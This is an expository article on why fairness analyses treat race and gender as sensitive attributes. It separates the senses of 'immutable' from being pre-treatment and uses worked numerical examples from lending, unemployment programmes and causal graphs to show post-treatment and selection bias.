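# Immutability as a reason to treat race and gender as sensitive attributes

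## What protected, immutable and pre-treatment mean

A fairness analysis examines whether a decision procedure, such as a bank's process for granting loans, treats some groups of people worse than others. To check its own lending, a bank must first decide which traits to group applicants by, usually race and gender. One common reason for using these traits is that they are immutable, meaning that nobody chooses them or can readily change them, and that people have them long before they apply for a loan. This reason combines a statistical claim with a moral one, and the terms people use to state it have more than one meaning.

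### Why the choice of trait needs a reason

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, set out the lender's problem in a notation that much of the field shares. Write A for the trait under examination, X for the other things the lender knows about an applicant (credit history, employment), D for the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the borrower repays. The lender knows A and X when it decides. It learns Y later, and only for the people who got a loan. A fairness check is a comparison across values of A. The simplest check requires equal approval rates:

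P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a′)

Another requires equal approval rates among the applicants who would in fact repay, which means adding the condition Y = 1 to both sides.

These formulas don't restrict A, which could stand for race or for month of birth. Philosophers have met the same difficulty in defining discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry includes their test cases of people born in pink hospitals and a customer whom a restaurant turns away for being a Scorpio. A lender that tested every such division would find gaps in some of them by chance alone, and would have no way to tell which gaps should concern it.

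In credit, employment and housing, the law names protected characteristics, which are traits on the basis of which it forbids or restricts unequal treatment. Listing these traits does not explain why they are protected. A sensitive attribute is, more broadly, any trait whose link to decisions or outcomes an analyst examines. Mitchell and colleagues note that a trait may deserve this attention because of a history of oppression, even if no statute mentions it.

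In practice, fairness research concentrates on a few protected attributes. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 publications on fair machine learning and the 36 datasets behind them, and found no dataset that recorded religion. It also cites a count of papers at two leading conferences on AI and ethics, which mention race and gender roughly ten times as often as religion, disability, socioeconomic status or sexual orientation. This focus is partly a matter of convenience, since analysts can only test attributes that their datasets contain.

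### Treatment, and what comes before it

In causal research, a "treatment" is any decision, policy or event whose effects researchers want to know. A pre-treatment variable is one the treatment cannot affect, usually because its value was set earlier. A post-treatment variable is one the treatment may have changed. If the treatment is the bank's decision, the income on the application form is pre-treatment and the applicant's bank balance a year later is post-treatment. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) builds this order into its definitions, so the outcome arises only after the sensitive attribute, the other features and the treatment have their values.

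A causal graph shows such relations. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable affects the second. A variable with no arrow leading into it is a root node. An effect cannot come before its cause, so no arrow can lead from the loan decision to a trait the applicant already had.

### Three senses of "immutable"

Calling a trait immutable can mean that the person played no part in acquiring it, or that they cannot change it, however they acquired it. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, describes a legal tradition that covers both senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry likewise defines immutability so that either is enough. In a third sense, a trait is immutable if the decision under study does not change it, whether or not the person chose it or could change it. *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset*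 (2025), which concerns methods for recommending interventions to particular groups, uses this third sense. It treats age and gender as immutable because no recommendation can change them, and education as mutable because a recommendation to take a doctorate can change it.

Most traits do not get the same answer in all three columns.

| Trait | Unchosen in origin? | Unchangeable by the person? | Unaffected by a loan decision? |
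|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes, on the usual view | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes, though it rises every year | Yes |
| Religion | Often, when parents pass it on | No | Almost always |
| Acquired disability | Depends on how it came about | Often | Yes, if it came before the decision |
| Marital status | Usually not, though widowhood is an exception | Partly | Only as it stood before the decision |

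Religion and acquired disability show that not choosing an attribute is different from being unable to change it. A child raised in a faith did not choose it but can leave it as an adult. Someone whose drinking led to liver disease, one of Wachter's examples, had some part in acquiring the condition and may be unable to get rid of it. Anyone who thinks immutability matters morally has to decide whether it is meant to help people who did not choose an attribute or people who cannot change it.

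Age raises a different problem because it changes constantly even though people can't control it. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) assumes that a person's sensitive attribute stays the same over time, which is false for age. The paper concedes that the assumption is controversial, partly because someone assigned one religion at birth may later have another.

With marital status, the answer in the last column depends on the date. A refusal cannot alter what the applicant's marital status was on the day she applied. It might strain the household's finances and contribute to a divorce a year later. And if the treatment were a tax reform that favoured married couples, a change in who marries could be one of its main effects. So "unaffected by the decision" is a much weaker condition than the word "immutable" suggests, since any trait passes if someone records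 it early enough. It is clearer to call that condition "pre-treatment" and to keep "immutable" for the two senses that concern the person. (Courts have stretched even those, to reach traits that are constructively immutable, meaning that a person could change them only at a cost to identity that no one should have to pay.)

### Two things the treatment can be

Whether race is a pre-treatment variable depends on what the treatment is, and fairness researchers use "treatment" in two ways. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues divide causal definitions of fairness accordingly into those that concern the effects of decisions and those that concern the effects of race, gender and other protected characteristics on decisions.

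When the decision is the treatment, race or gender is a background variable that sorts people into groups. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, studied Swiss unemployment offices, which assign jobseekers to training courses and other programmes. In their data 43.6 per cent of women and 39.7 per cent of men became long-term unemployed, and they simulated how different rules for assigning places would change that gap. To do so they assumed that a new rule would leave the joint distribution of A and X as it was:

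P_pre(A = a, X = x) = P_post(A = a, X = x)

They admit that this is strictly false, because some people who find work through a programme will lose it again and come back with a different employment history. This is a problem only for X, which includes employment history. A training course doesn't change a person's gender, which is why gender is such a convenient choice for A.

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) uses a similar design, in which a judge must detain or release an arrested person. Each arrestee has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the person would do if detained, and Y(0) is what the person would do if released. Together these place people in classes, such as those who would commit a new crime either way and those who would never commit one. The judge is fair, on this definition, if the chance of detention within each class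 does not depend on race. In the paper's example, the judge detains 80 per cent of the people who would offend either way and 20 per cent of those who never would, in both racial groups. The pair of potential outcomes counts as pre-treatment even though nobody can observe both, while the outcome that follows the judge's decision is post-treatment.

Other researchers make race itself the treatment. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) describes this as the typical approach to estimating fairness. Under the best-known criterion of this kind, from *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), a decision is fair to an applicant if it would have been the same had the applicant's race been different. Everything that race may have influenced is then post-treatment. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) point out in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* that if gender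 is largely determined at conception, almost every measurable variable comes after it. The same income figure can therefore be pre-treatment in a study of a bank's decision and post-treatment in a study of the effects of race.

Immutability makes race a stable background variable for studying a decision. But one school in statistics holds that only things someone could in principle manipulate can be causes, and *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) notes that this rule excludes race and gender as treatments because they are immutable. Researchers often get around the rule by studying the race or sex that a decision-maker believes a person to have, which an experimenter can vary by changing the name on a résumé.

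Even researchers who accept race as a treatment must say which effect they mean. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, distinguishes the effect of race with all other traits held equal from the effect when associated traits vary along with race. In data from a Spanish-language campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed a preference for candidates of their own ethnicity only when the measured effect let associated traits vary.

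### The argument in steps

With "treatment" meaning the decision under study, the argument from immutability runs:

1. A fairness comparison needs groups that are fixed before the decision, so that the decision cannot alter who belongs to which group.
2. Disadvantaging people for traits they did not choose is presumptively unfair, that is, unfair unless someone can justify it.
3. Race and gender are fixed before the decision, and people do not choose them.
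4. Race and gender are therefore natural sensitive attributes.

A trait can meet the requirement about timing without meeting the premise about choice, and the reverse is also possible. A loan applicant who picked her university at eighteen chose it, but she did so well before the loan decision. A detainee who is injured in jail didn't choose the injury, but it came after the judge's decision and may have resulted from it. The requirement and the premise therefore need separate defences, because a statistical argument for fixing groups in advance doesn't support the claim that unchosen disadvantage is unfair, and a moral argument for that claim doesn't establish when an analyst should record group membership.

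The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because the steps at most make race and gender eligible, and they do the same for many other attributes. A person's star sign is also unchosen and fixed at birth, so neither timing nor lack of choice distinguishes race from star signs. Wachter cites the legal philosopher Patrick Shin, who counts star signs, singing ability and mathematical skill as immutable and, for some people, important to who they are. Shin nonetheless thinks that an employer who decided on such grounds would not be discriminating in the legal sense.

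### What legal systems protect

Legal lists of protected traits include some that people can choose, which suggests that lack of choice is not what earns a trait protection. Simson and colleagues compared six human rights instruments, among them the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African, Arab and EU charters, with US law on fair lending and EU law on fair hiring. Race, sex or gender, and religion or creed appear in all eight sources. Disability and property, or some near equivalent such as wealth, each appear in five. Age, which nobody can choose or alter, appears in only four, the same number as political opinion. Marital status appears only in the US lending rules.

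National laws vary further in what they protect. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) mentions that South Africa protects HIV status and New Zealand protects political opinion, and that the main US statute on age discrimination in employment covers only workers from about the age of 40. Immutability alone doesn't explain that age limit, since younger workers can't choose their age either.

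Lists of this kind record what lawmakers protected, but not why. A defender of immutability could answer that nobody can believe at will, or that religion is protected because of a separate concern for freedom of conscience. But the second answer concedes that there are grounds for protection other than lack of choice. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) similarly conclude in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that, since a person could, at least in theory, decide to abandon a faith, such grounds must involve more than immutability.

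Researchers do not always appeal to immutability either. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), another study of Swiss programmes for the unemployed, treats gender and nationality as sensitive attributes, even though foreign residents can become Swiss citizens. One reason it gives is that Austria quickly dropped a pilot algorithm after public criticism over unequal treatment by gender and nationality.

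Whether a lender may use marital status can depend on the country. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced applicants. US law forbids the bank to refuse loans on the basis of marital status, however accurate the model is. Britain's Equality Act lists marriage and civil partnership among its nine protected characteristics, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this protection does not cover services offered to the public, including financial services.

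## Why groups must be fixed before the decision being judged

The argument from immutability begins with timing because a decision can change who belongs to a group. If a decision changes who is married, for example, comparing married and unmarried people afterward can give the wrong answer about whom the decision harmed.

### When an attribute counts as pre-treatment

Let d stand for an option open to the decision-maker, such as granting or refusing a loan, or keeping or replacing a tax rule. Write A(d) for the value that a person's attribute would take if the decision-maker chose d. The attribute is pre-treatment if, for every person and any two options d and d′:

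A(d) = A(d′)

Date of birth always meets this condition. Marital status a year after a loan decision fails it for anyone who would have stayed married with the loan and divorced without it. The condition applies to each person separately, so stable totals are not enough. If a tax reform led ten couples to divorce and ten other couples to marry, the number of married people would stay the same, but the married group would have different members.

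The date of a record is only a rough guide to whether the decision could have affected it. *Post-treatment problems* (Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre, 2025) notes that a variable measured after treatment is not post-treatment if the treatment cannot affect it. A bank can ask for dates of birth a year after its decision, for example, because the decision cannot change them. A record made before a decision can still be affected by it if people know the decision is coming. If a government announces in January that a tax break for married couples will start in July, some couples may marry in the spring because of it, and a survey taken in June would then already reflect the reform.

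How much a failure matters depends on what the analyst compares. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* distinguishes "action fairness", which concerns who gets which treatment, from "value fairness", which concerns the outcomes that follow. An analyst who compares approval rates can use the marital status on each application form, because the applicant filled in the form before the bank decided. Outcomes are recorded later, often in a new survey or an updated register, and the decision may have affected the marital status recorded there.

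### A worked example

Suppose that 80 of 100 married people in a town are financially secure, and that 50 of 100 unmarried people are. A new benefits rule then makes 20 of the secure married people insecure. Those 20 people, who make up ten couples, separate because of the strain. (The numbers are invented, but marriage does respond to money and work.)

| | Married and secure | Unmarried and secure | Gap |
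|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 points |
| After the rule, by original status | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 points |
| After the rule, by current status | 60 of 80 (75%) | 50 of 120 (41.7%) | 33.3 points |

The last two rows describe the same 200 people on the same day, and 110 of them are secure in both. Everyone who lost security was married when the rule came in. Grouping by current status counts these people as unmarried, so the unmarried group's rate of security appears to fall by 8.3 points, even though nobody who was unmarried at the start lost security. The married group's rate appears to fall by only 5 points. An official who saw only current status would conclude that the rule had mainly hurt unmarried people, and might send compensation to the wrong group.

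The gap of 33.3 points still accurately describes the town. A charity deciding whom to help would want to know that unmarried people are now much less likely to be secure. But the figure doesn't measure what the rule did to either group. The gap of 10 points doesn't make the rule fair either, since the gap narrowed only because 20 people became worse off.

If the ten couples were instead going to separate anyway, they would have been unmarried and secure under the old rule. Then 70 of 120 unmarried people (58.3%) would have been secure, against 60 of 80 married people (75%), a gap of 16.7 points. Under the new rule the gap is 33.3 points, as in the previous example. This time each person has the same marital status under either rule, so the comparison is sound, and the rule did widen the gap by 16.7 points. An analyst can't tell which of these two stories is true from figures before and after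 the rule, and would need to know why the couples separated.

### Why a randomised trial does not solve the problem

Post-treatment bias is the general name for this kind of error, and random assignment does not remove it. Suppose that a government had introduced the benefits rule in some towns and not in others, choosing them at random, and that every town had started out like the one above. Let Y be 1 if a person is secure, and let d = 1 stand for the new rule and d = 0 for the old one. An analyst who compares people with marital status a across the two sets of towns is comparing these two quantities:

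P(Y(1) = 1 | A(1) = a) and P(Y(0) = 1 | A(0) = a)

The expression on the left covers people who have status a under the new rule, and the one on the right covers people who have it under the old rule. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that these are different sets of people unless A(1) = A(0). In the example, 75 per cent of married people are secure in towns with the rule and 80 per cent in towns without it, but this apparent loss of 5 points is not the rule's effect on any group. The loss is 20 points among people who were married at the start. It is zero among people who would be married under either rule, because 60 of those 80 people are secure in both cases.

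Hazlett and colleagues describe another bias, which arises when something the analyst cannot see affects both group membership and the outcome. For example, if couples in debt are more likely both to separate under pressure and to be insecure, then the couples who stay married despite the rule will have less debt, on average, than married couples elsewhere. Some of the difference in security between the two sets of towns would then come from debt.

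The same problem arises when medical trials compare survivors. The textbook's example is a trial of 861 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, whose ventilators delivered either smaller or traditional volumes of air. About 75 per cent of patients survived on smaller volumes and 65 per cent on traditional ones. Yet among the survivors, 16.8 per cent of those on smaller volumes could breathe unaided by day 28, compared with 21.3 per cent of those on traditional volumes. A treatment that saves more lives may keep more of the weakest patients alive, which makes its survivors look worse as a group.

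As a remedy, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002 to group people by the pair of values A(1) and A(0), much as Imai and Jiang group arrestees by what they would do if detained or released. This method gives the right answer in the benefits example, since the whole loss falls on the 20 people who are married under the old rule and unmarried under the new one. In real data, one of the two values is always hidden, so the method may yield only a range. For patients who would have survived on either ventilator setting, the textbook's analysis shows only that smaller volumes lowered the share breathing unaided by between 1.9 and 17.6 percentage points. Even that range assumes that no patient who would have survived on traditional volumes would have died on smaller ones. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to include no effect at all. If the treatment could not affect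 the attribute, simply comparing averages would have been enough.

The direction of the bias depends on which people change groups. When surgeons examine more lymph nodes, they find that cancer has spread in some patients whom a less thorough search would have classed as early-stage. These patients tend to do worse than the rest of the early-stage group and better than the rest of the later-stage group, so reclassifying them raises the survival rate of both groups, although no patient has benefited. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* (Androutsopoulou, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) discusses this effect, known as the Will Rogers phenomenon, and cites a study of 16,800 lung cancer patients with no detected spread to the lymph nodes. Their survival rose with the number of nodes examined, up to roughly 11 to 16, and the study's explanation was fewer staging errors rather than better treatment.

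### Forecasting a gap between fixed groups

An attribute that stays the same lets an analyst do more than avoid errors of this kind. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, show how to predict a policy's effect on the gender gap in long-term unemployment before anyone adopts the policy. They consider an employment office that plans to use predicted risk to decide who gets a place on a training programme. A is gender, X is everything else in a jobseeker's file, D is the programme the office assigns, and Y is 1 if the person becomes long-term unemployed. Their formula is:

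P_post(Y = y | A = a) = Σ P_pre(Y = y | A = a, X = x, D = d) × P_pre(X = x | A = a) × P_post(D = d | A = a, X = x)

The sum runs over every combination of x and d that would occur under the new policy. Its parts are:

- **P_pre(Y = y | A = a, X = x, D = d):** how often people of this gender, with these features and on this programme, had outcome y in the existing records.
- **P_pre(X = x | A = a):** the share of people of this gender who have these features, again from the existing records.
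- **P_post(D = d | A = a, X = x):** the chance that the new policy would assign such people to programme d, which the analyst works out from the proposal.

The formula depends on several assumptions. The records must include every common cause of programme assignments and outcomes. Each programme must remain as effective as before for each kind of person, and the policy must not send people to a programme that nobody like them has attended. The last assumption, introduced earlier with the Swiss study, is "no feedback", which means that the mix of gender and other features among the newly unemployed stays the same.

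This is not strictly true, but Zezulka and Genin hope the error is small because people with jobs far outnumber the unemployed and the office's programmes have little effect on that larger group.

The fact that gender is fixed guarantees only part of this assumption, because a training course can still change which women come back to the office. If training keeps the best-educated women in work, the women who register in later years will have less education on average, and the old figures for P(X = x | A = a) will no longer be right.

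Zezulka and Genin illustrate the method with a toy model in which half of the newly unemployed are women. In the model, 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of everyone else have care obligations, such as young children, and 20 per cent of each group is highly educated. The chance of long-term unemployment starts at 50 per cent. Care obligations add 30 percentage points, while high education and a programme place each subtract 20. At first the office gives places at random to 40 per cent of people. One alternative, based on practice in Flanders, gives places to the people at highest risk. Another, based on an Austrian proposal, favours people at medium risk, on the theory that programmes do little for the rest.

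| Policy | Women with a place | Others with a place | Long-term unemployed women | Long-term unemployed others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places | 40% | 40% | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Highest risk first | 60% | 20% | 52% | 48% | 4 points |
| Middling risk first | 29% | 56% | 58% | 41% | 17 points |

The row for "highest risk first" is easy to check by hand. In this model the people at highest risk are exactly those with care obligations, so all of them get a place and nobody else does. Averaged over levels of education, 56 per cent of people with care obligations and a place become long-term unemployed, as do 46 per cent of people with neither. Weighting these rates by the share of each gender with care obligations gives:

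Women: 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.52

Others: 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.48

The "middling risk" policy serves women poorly because it excludes those with care obligations and little education, who make up nearly half of all women in the model. Overall long-term unemployment is 49 or 50 per cent under all three policies, so only the comparison by gender shows how much the policies differ.

These large swings come from the invented numbers. When Zezulka and Genin (2024) ran similar policies on the records of 32,148 Swiss jobseekers, both narrowed the gap. Assuming that caseworkers chose the best available programme for each person, the gap fell from 3.9 points to 3.2 when places went to people at the highest risk, and to 3.4 when they went to people at medium risk. The Swiss results therefore do not support the toy model's warning about the Austrian approach.

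### When decisions repeat

An office that makes one decision about each person needs only one record of each trait. Lenders make repeated decisions about the same person, and a refusal this year affects that person's application next year. Researchers on long-term fairness model such sequences, and most assume that nobody changes group between decisions.

*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* shows how much work this assumption does. In its main example a bank wants a lending policy under which two groups will eventually have the same spread of credit scores. Write S for the sensitive attribute, X_t for a person's score at time t, and μ_t(x | s) for the share of group s with score x. The shares change from one period to the next according to:

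μ_{t+1}(k | s) = Σ_x μ_t(x | s) × P(X_{t+1} = k | X_t = x, S = s)

S, unlike the score, has no time subscript, so each group is a closed population whose long-run state can be calculated separately. If people could switch groups, the equation would need extra terms for arrivals and departures. The bank could also close the measured gap between groups with a policy that moved people between them, without improving anyone's score.

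Later work keeps the assumption or relaxes it only slightly. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes gender and race as "naturally time-independent" and adds that age changes but leaves people in the same order. Their ranking from youngest to oldest does stay the same, but a group such as "over 40" still gains members every year. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines long-term fairness as an equal expected gain in qualifications across groups. A group's average gain is hard to interpret unless the group has the same members at the start and the end.

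Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, also hold the sensitive attribute constant, citing earlier practice. They study a different gap in the lender's knowledge, which is that it learns whether people can repay only if it lends to them. They prove that equality among accepted applicants does not guarantee equality among all applicants. One of their fairness measures compares approval rates among people who would repay. Among accepted applicants the approval rate is 100 per cent by definition, so the gap between groups on this measure is always zero, however biased the lender is. Race never changes in this model, but the comparison still fails because the lender's own decisions determine who is included. Police records have a similar problem. Hazlett and colleagues point out that records of traffic stops leave out every driver the police chose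 not to stop.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest filling in the missing answers with predictions, and they calculate the resulting error. For the gap in ability to repay, the error is r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀, where r is a group's rejection rate and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among its rejected applicants. If the lender rejects 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, and the predictions overstate repayment among those rejected by 10 and 5 points respectively, the measured gap will be off by 3 points.

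A few researchers allow group membership to change over time. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) attaches a time to each record of membership, so one person can belong to different groups at different times. Its examples are a job applicant who is older when she reapplies and a bank customer who makes a payment from another continent while travelling. This works well for those cases because the decisions being judged don't change the applicant's age or the customer's location. It would not fix the benefits example. A time stamp shows when the 20 people became unmarried, but an analyst who adds up outcomes by current group will still count their losses as losses for unmarried people.

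### Fixed by timing and fixed by nature

An attribute can therefore meet the condition A(d) = A(d′) either because someone recorded it before the decision could affect it, or because no decision could change it. In the second case, the date of the record doesn't matter.

For a single decision, it is enough that a trait is fixed before the decision is made. The Swiss study compares citizens with non-citizens and finds that 35.7 per cent of citizens and 51.5 per cent of non-citizens became long-term unemployed, a gap of 15.8 points, or about four times the gender gap. It also finds that giving priority to people at highest risk narrowed the gender gap especially sharply among married non-citizens. These comparisons are sound because citizenship and marital status describe people as they were when they registered, even though both can change later. An analyst can therefore study marital status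 or religion in this way without showing that it is immutable.

Such care about dates is unnecessary when a trait is immutable in the sense that it is in place before the decision and nothing later can alter it. Race and gender meet this standard on the usual view of them, and so does month of birth. A person's inability to change a trait is not enough, since the detainee injured in jail may never recover, yet his injury is still post-treatment.

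The guarantee becomes valuable when there is more than one decision or when an agency overwrites its records. Suppose a bank refuses a married woman in 2024, and she divorces partly because of the refusal and applies again in 2026. Her divorce is pre-treatment for the second decision but post-treatment for the two decisions taken together, so an analyst measuring their combined effect needs her 2024 status, which the bank may have deleted when it updated her file. But if the bank treats divorced applicants badly in 2026, an analyst who still counts her as married will miss it. Her race and date of birth are the same in both years, so an analyst who groups applicants by either can follow the same groups through any number of decisions and still see how the bank treats them now.

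## Race and gender as starting points in a causal graph

Immutability matters in a different way when race or gender is itself the treatment. The analyst then asks what would have happened to an applicant if her race had been different, and the answer depends on both the causes and the effects of race. Nothing in a person's later life can cause a trait that was fixed at birth, so many researchers draw race and gender as root nodes, with no arrows leading into them.

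### The same person with a different attribute

Nobody can observe one applicant as a member of two races, so researchers calculate the second case from a causal model. The model consists of a causal graph and an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its causes and of background factors, U, that nobody has measured. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. Let N be 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, let income, I, run from 0 to 1, and suppose that:

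I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The analyst works out his background factor, which is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. She then sets N to 0, keeps the background factor at 0.2, and recalculates his income as 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The authority's model is fair to Bob if it predicts the same chance of fraud for him as for an immigrant with an income of 0.7.

*Counterfactual Fairness* states the general condition. Write Ŷ for the prediction, and A ← a′ for the step in which the analyst sets the attribute to a′. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take:

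P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides start from an actual person with features x and attribute a. The left side is the chance of prediction y for that person as they are. The right side is the chance of the same prediction if their attribute had been a′ and everything that depends on it had changed accordingly.

Just as Bob's income had to change along with his nationality, changing the entry for race in a file requires changing the other entries that race influences. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that the other entries would stay the same, because this implies that a sensitive attribute has no influence on them.

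Leaving race out of the model does not guarantee fairness either. In one example from *Counterfactual Fairness*, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's liking for red equals their aggression, plus 1 if they belong to that race. An insurer that knows a customer's race can subtract the 1 to recover the aggression, but one that ignores race will overcharge the whole group.

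The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the attribute, A, does not affect. A descendant of A is any variable that a chain of arrows from A leads to. If a prediction uses neither A nor its descendants, changing A cannot change the prediction. The analyst's main task is therefore to identify A's descendants.

### Why the causes of race must be sensitive too

A rule that avoids the descendants of race can still use the causes of race. A mother's race affects her child's race, not the reverse, so it is not a descendant. A lender that listed only the applicant's own race as sensitive could therefore refuse everyone with a Black mother, and its rule would still avoid the descendants of race.

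*Counterfactual Fairness* attributes this result to the lender's list rather than to the definition. If the list includes race, it should also include every cause of race in the graph, a requirement called ancestral closure.

Closure requires the causes of a sensitive attribute to be treated as sensitive too, so an attribute with few recorded causes adds little else to the list. Religion can depend on where a person comes from, so including it would also add place of origin. Marital status is affected by money and work, so including it would add income and employment, and a lender could hardly judge credit without them. This is a practical reason to prefer attributes fixed at birth, and it doesn't depend on any view about choice or blame.

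But whether a list is closed depends on what the dataset contains. If the lender never recorded the mother's race, the applicant's race has no parent in the graph and the list is closed automatically. The parents' circumstances still influenced the applicant's life, but the analyst can't see them.

### What the root-node assumption buys

Researchers rarely know the true graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs, by the count that Valério and colleagues give, so they often use algorithms to search for the graphs that fit the data. Such a search can usually tell that two variables are connected, but often cannot tell which way the arrow points. Suppose that sex, study time and grades are all correlated, but that sex and grades are unrelated among students who study for the same number of hours. Three graphs fit this pattern:

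- sex → study time → grades
- sex ← study time ← grades
- sex ← study time → grades

No amount of this kind of data can show which graph is correct, but we know from common sense that studying doesn't change anyone's sex. If sex is a root node, only the first graph is possible, and both study time and grades are descendants of sex.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, prove that if the sensitive attribute is assumed to be a root node, every other variable can be classified as a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of it, even if the direction of some arrows elsewhere in the graph is unknown. The analyst can then choose the same variables as someone who knew the whole graph. Without the assumption, some variables may be only possible descendants, because the data don't determine whether they descend from the attribute.

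A cautious analyst has to discard the third class, which can make predictions less accurate. In simulated graphs with ten variables, where any variable could be the sensitive attribute, a model that used only definite non-descendants had an average prediction error of 1.137, while one that used the non-descendants in the true graph had an error of 1.065. The root-node assumption, when it is true, removes that difference.

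Zuo and colleagues also applied the method to the mathematics grades of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the root. In their search, they found that sex affected only four of the recorded variables: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Dropping these four variables and sex itself barely raised the prediction error, from 3.49 to 3.509, while measured unfairness fell from 0.761 to zero.

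The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the only graph available for simulating students of the other sex was the one already used to select the variables, so a good score was almost guaranteed. The root-node assumption also determines only which way an arrow points, not whether the arrow exists. If the search missed an effect of sex on a student's choice of school, for example, the prediction would reflect that effect and the test would not detect it.

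### Few earlier causes

The other supposed advantage of immutable traits concerns confounding, which occurs when something else affects both the attribute and the outcome. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* illustrates this with simulated hiring data in which the attribute is political belief. Employers hire 28.9 per cent of liberals and 37.3 per cent of conservatives, a gap of 8.4 points, even though being liberal raises a candidate's chance of a job by 2.7 points overall. Liberals are hired less often because they tend to be poorer in the data, and poverty lowers the chance of a job.

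If an attribute has no earlier causes, nothing can confound it in this way. The same paper argues that hidden confounders are less likely for sex and race because such traits generally have no causes that precede them. *Counterfactual Fairness* likewise expects demographic attributes to be free of confounding. In the notation of potential outcomes, with X(a) for the features a person would have if their attribute were a, the claim is that:

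X(a) is independent of A, for every value a

Statisticians call this condition ignorability. For sex, it means that if the men in a population had been born female, their features would on average match those of the actual women. A randomised trial meets the condition because chance decides who gets the drug. When the condition holds, the difference between two groups' averages equals the effect of the attribute, and the analyst does not need to adjust for anything.

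Sex at birth is close to random, and rich and poor parents in any region have daughters and sons in nearly equal numbers. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, accept ignorability for birth sex in a whole population, but only as an approximation.

They reject it for race. In the United States and many other Western countries, the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education and income and with the neighbourhood. These affect almost everything that a researcher might measure later. A difference in earnings between Black and white adults therefore combines what happened to them because of their race with what their parents were able to give them. Adding the parents' race to the graph does not help much, since it has the same correlations one generation back. (Some philosophers reply that this history is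 part of what race is, in which case there is no separate effect to isolate.)

So the immutability of race doesn't show that it is unconfounded. Nothing in an applicant's adult life can cause their race, but their parents' lives could affect both their race and their later outcomes. A trait that can't be changed can also be confounded if the person acquired it late. A worker who loses a hand in a factory can't undo the injury, but poverty may have led him to take the dangerous job and may also affect his loan application.

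### When the data leave people out

Even sex can become confounded if a dataset covers only part of the population. The main example in *Counterfactual Fairness* uses a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. A school wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The paper makes race and sex the root nodes and assumes that they affect every other variable, so the school has no non-descendants to base its predictions on.

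One of its solutions is to predict each applicant's college grade and LSAT score from race and sex alone, then keep only the differences between the actual and predicted values. These differences are supposed to reflect whatever about the applicant is unrelated to race or sex. Predictions based on them had an error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything.

Fawkes and colleagues object that everyone in the data had at least applied to law school. An invented example shows why this matters. In a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each sex are highly determined. Determined people score 80 on an exam and the rest score 60, whatever their sex. All the determined people apply to law school. Of the others, half the men apply but only a tenth of the women do, because people around these women discourage them from a legal career.

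| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Determined applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Other applicants | 250 | 50 |
| Share of applicants who are determined | 67% | 91% |
| Average score, everyone | 70 | 70 |
| Average score, applicants | 73.3 | 78.2 |

Sex has no effect on scores and no link with determination in the population, but among applicants it is linked with both. An analyst who sees only the applicants and treats sex as an unconfounded root will conclude that being female raises scores by 4.9 points. When the method of remainders removes this supposed effect, it penalises women for having got past an obstacle. A woman who scored 80 gets a remainder of 1.8, while a man with the same score gets 6.7.

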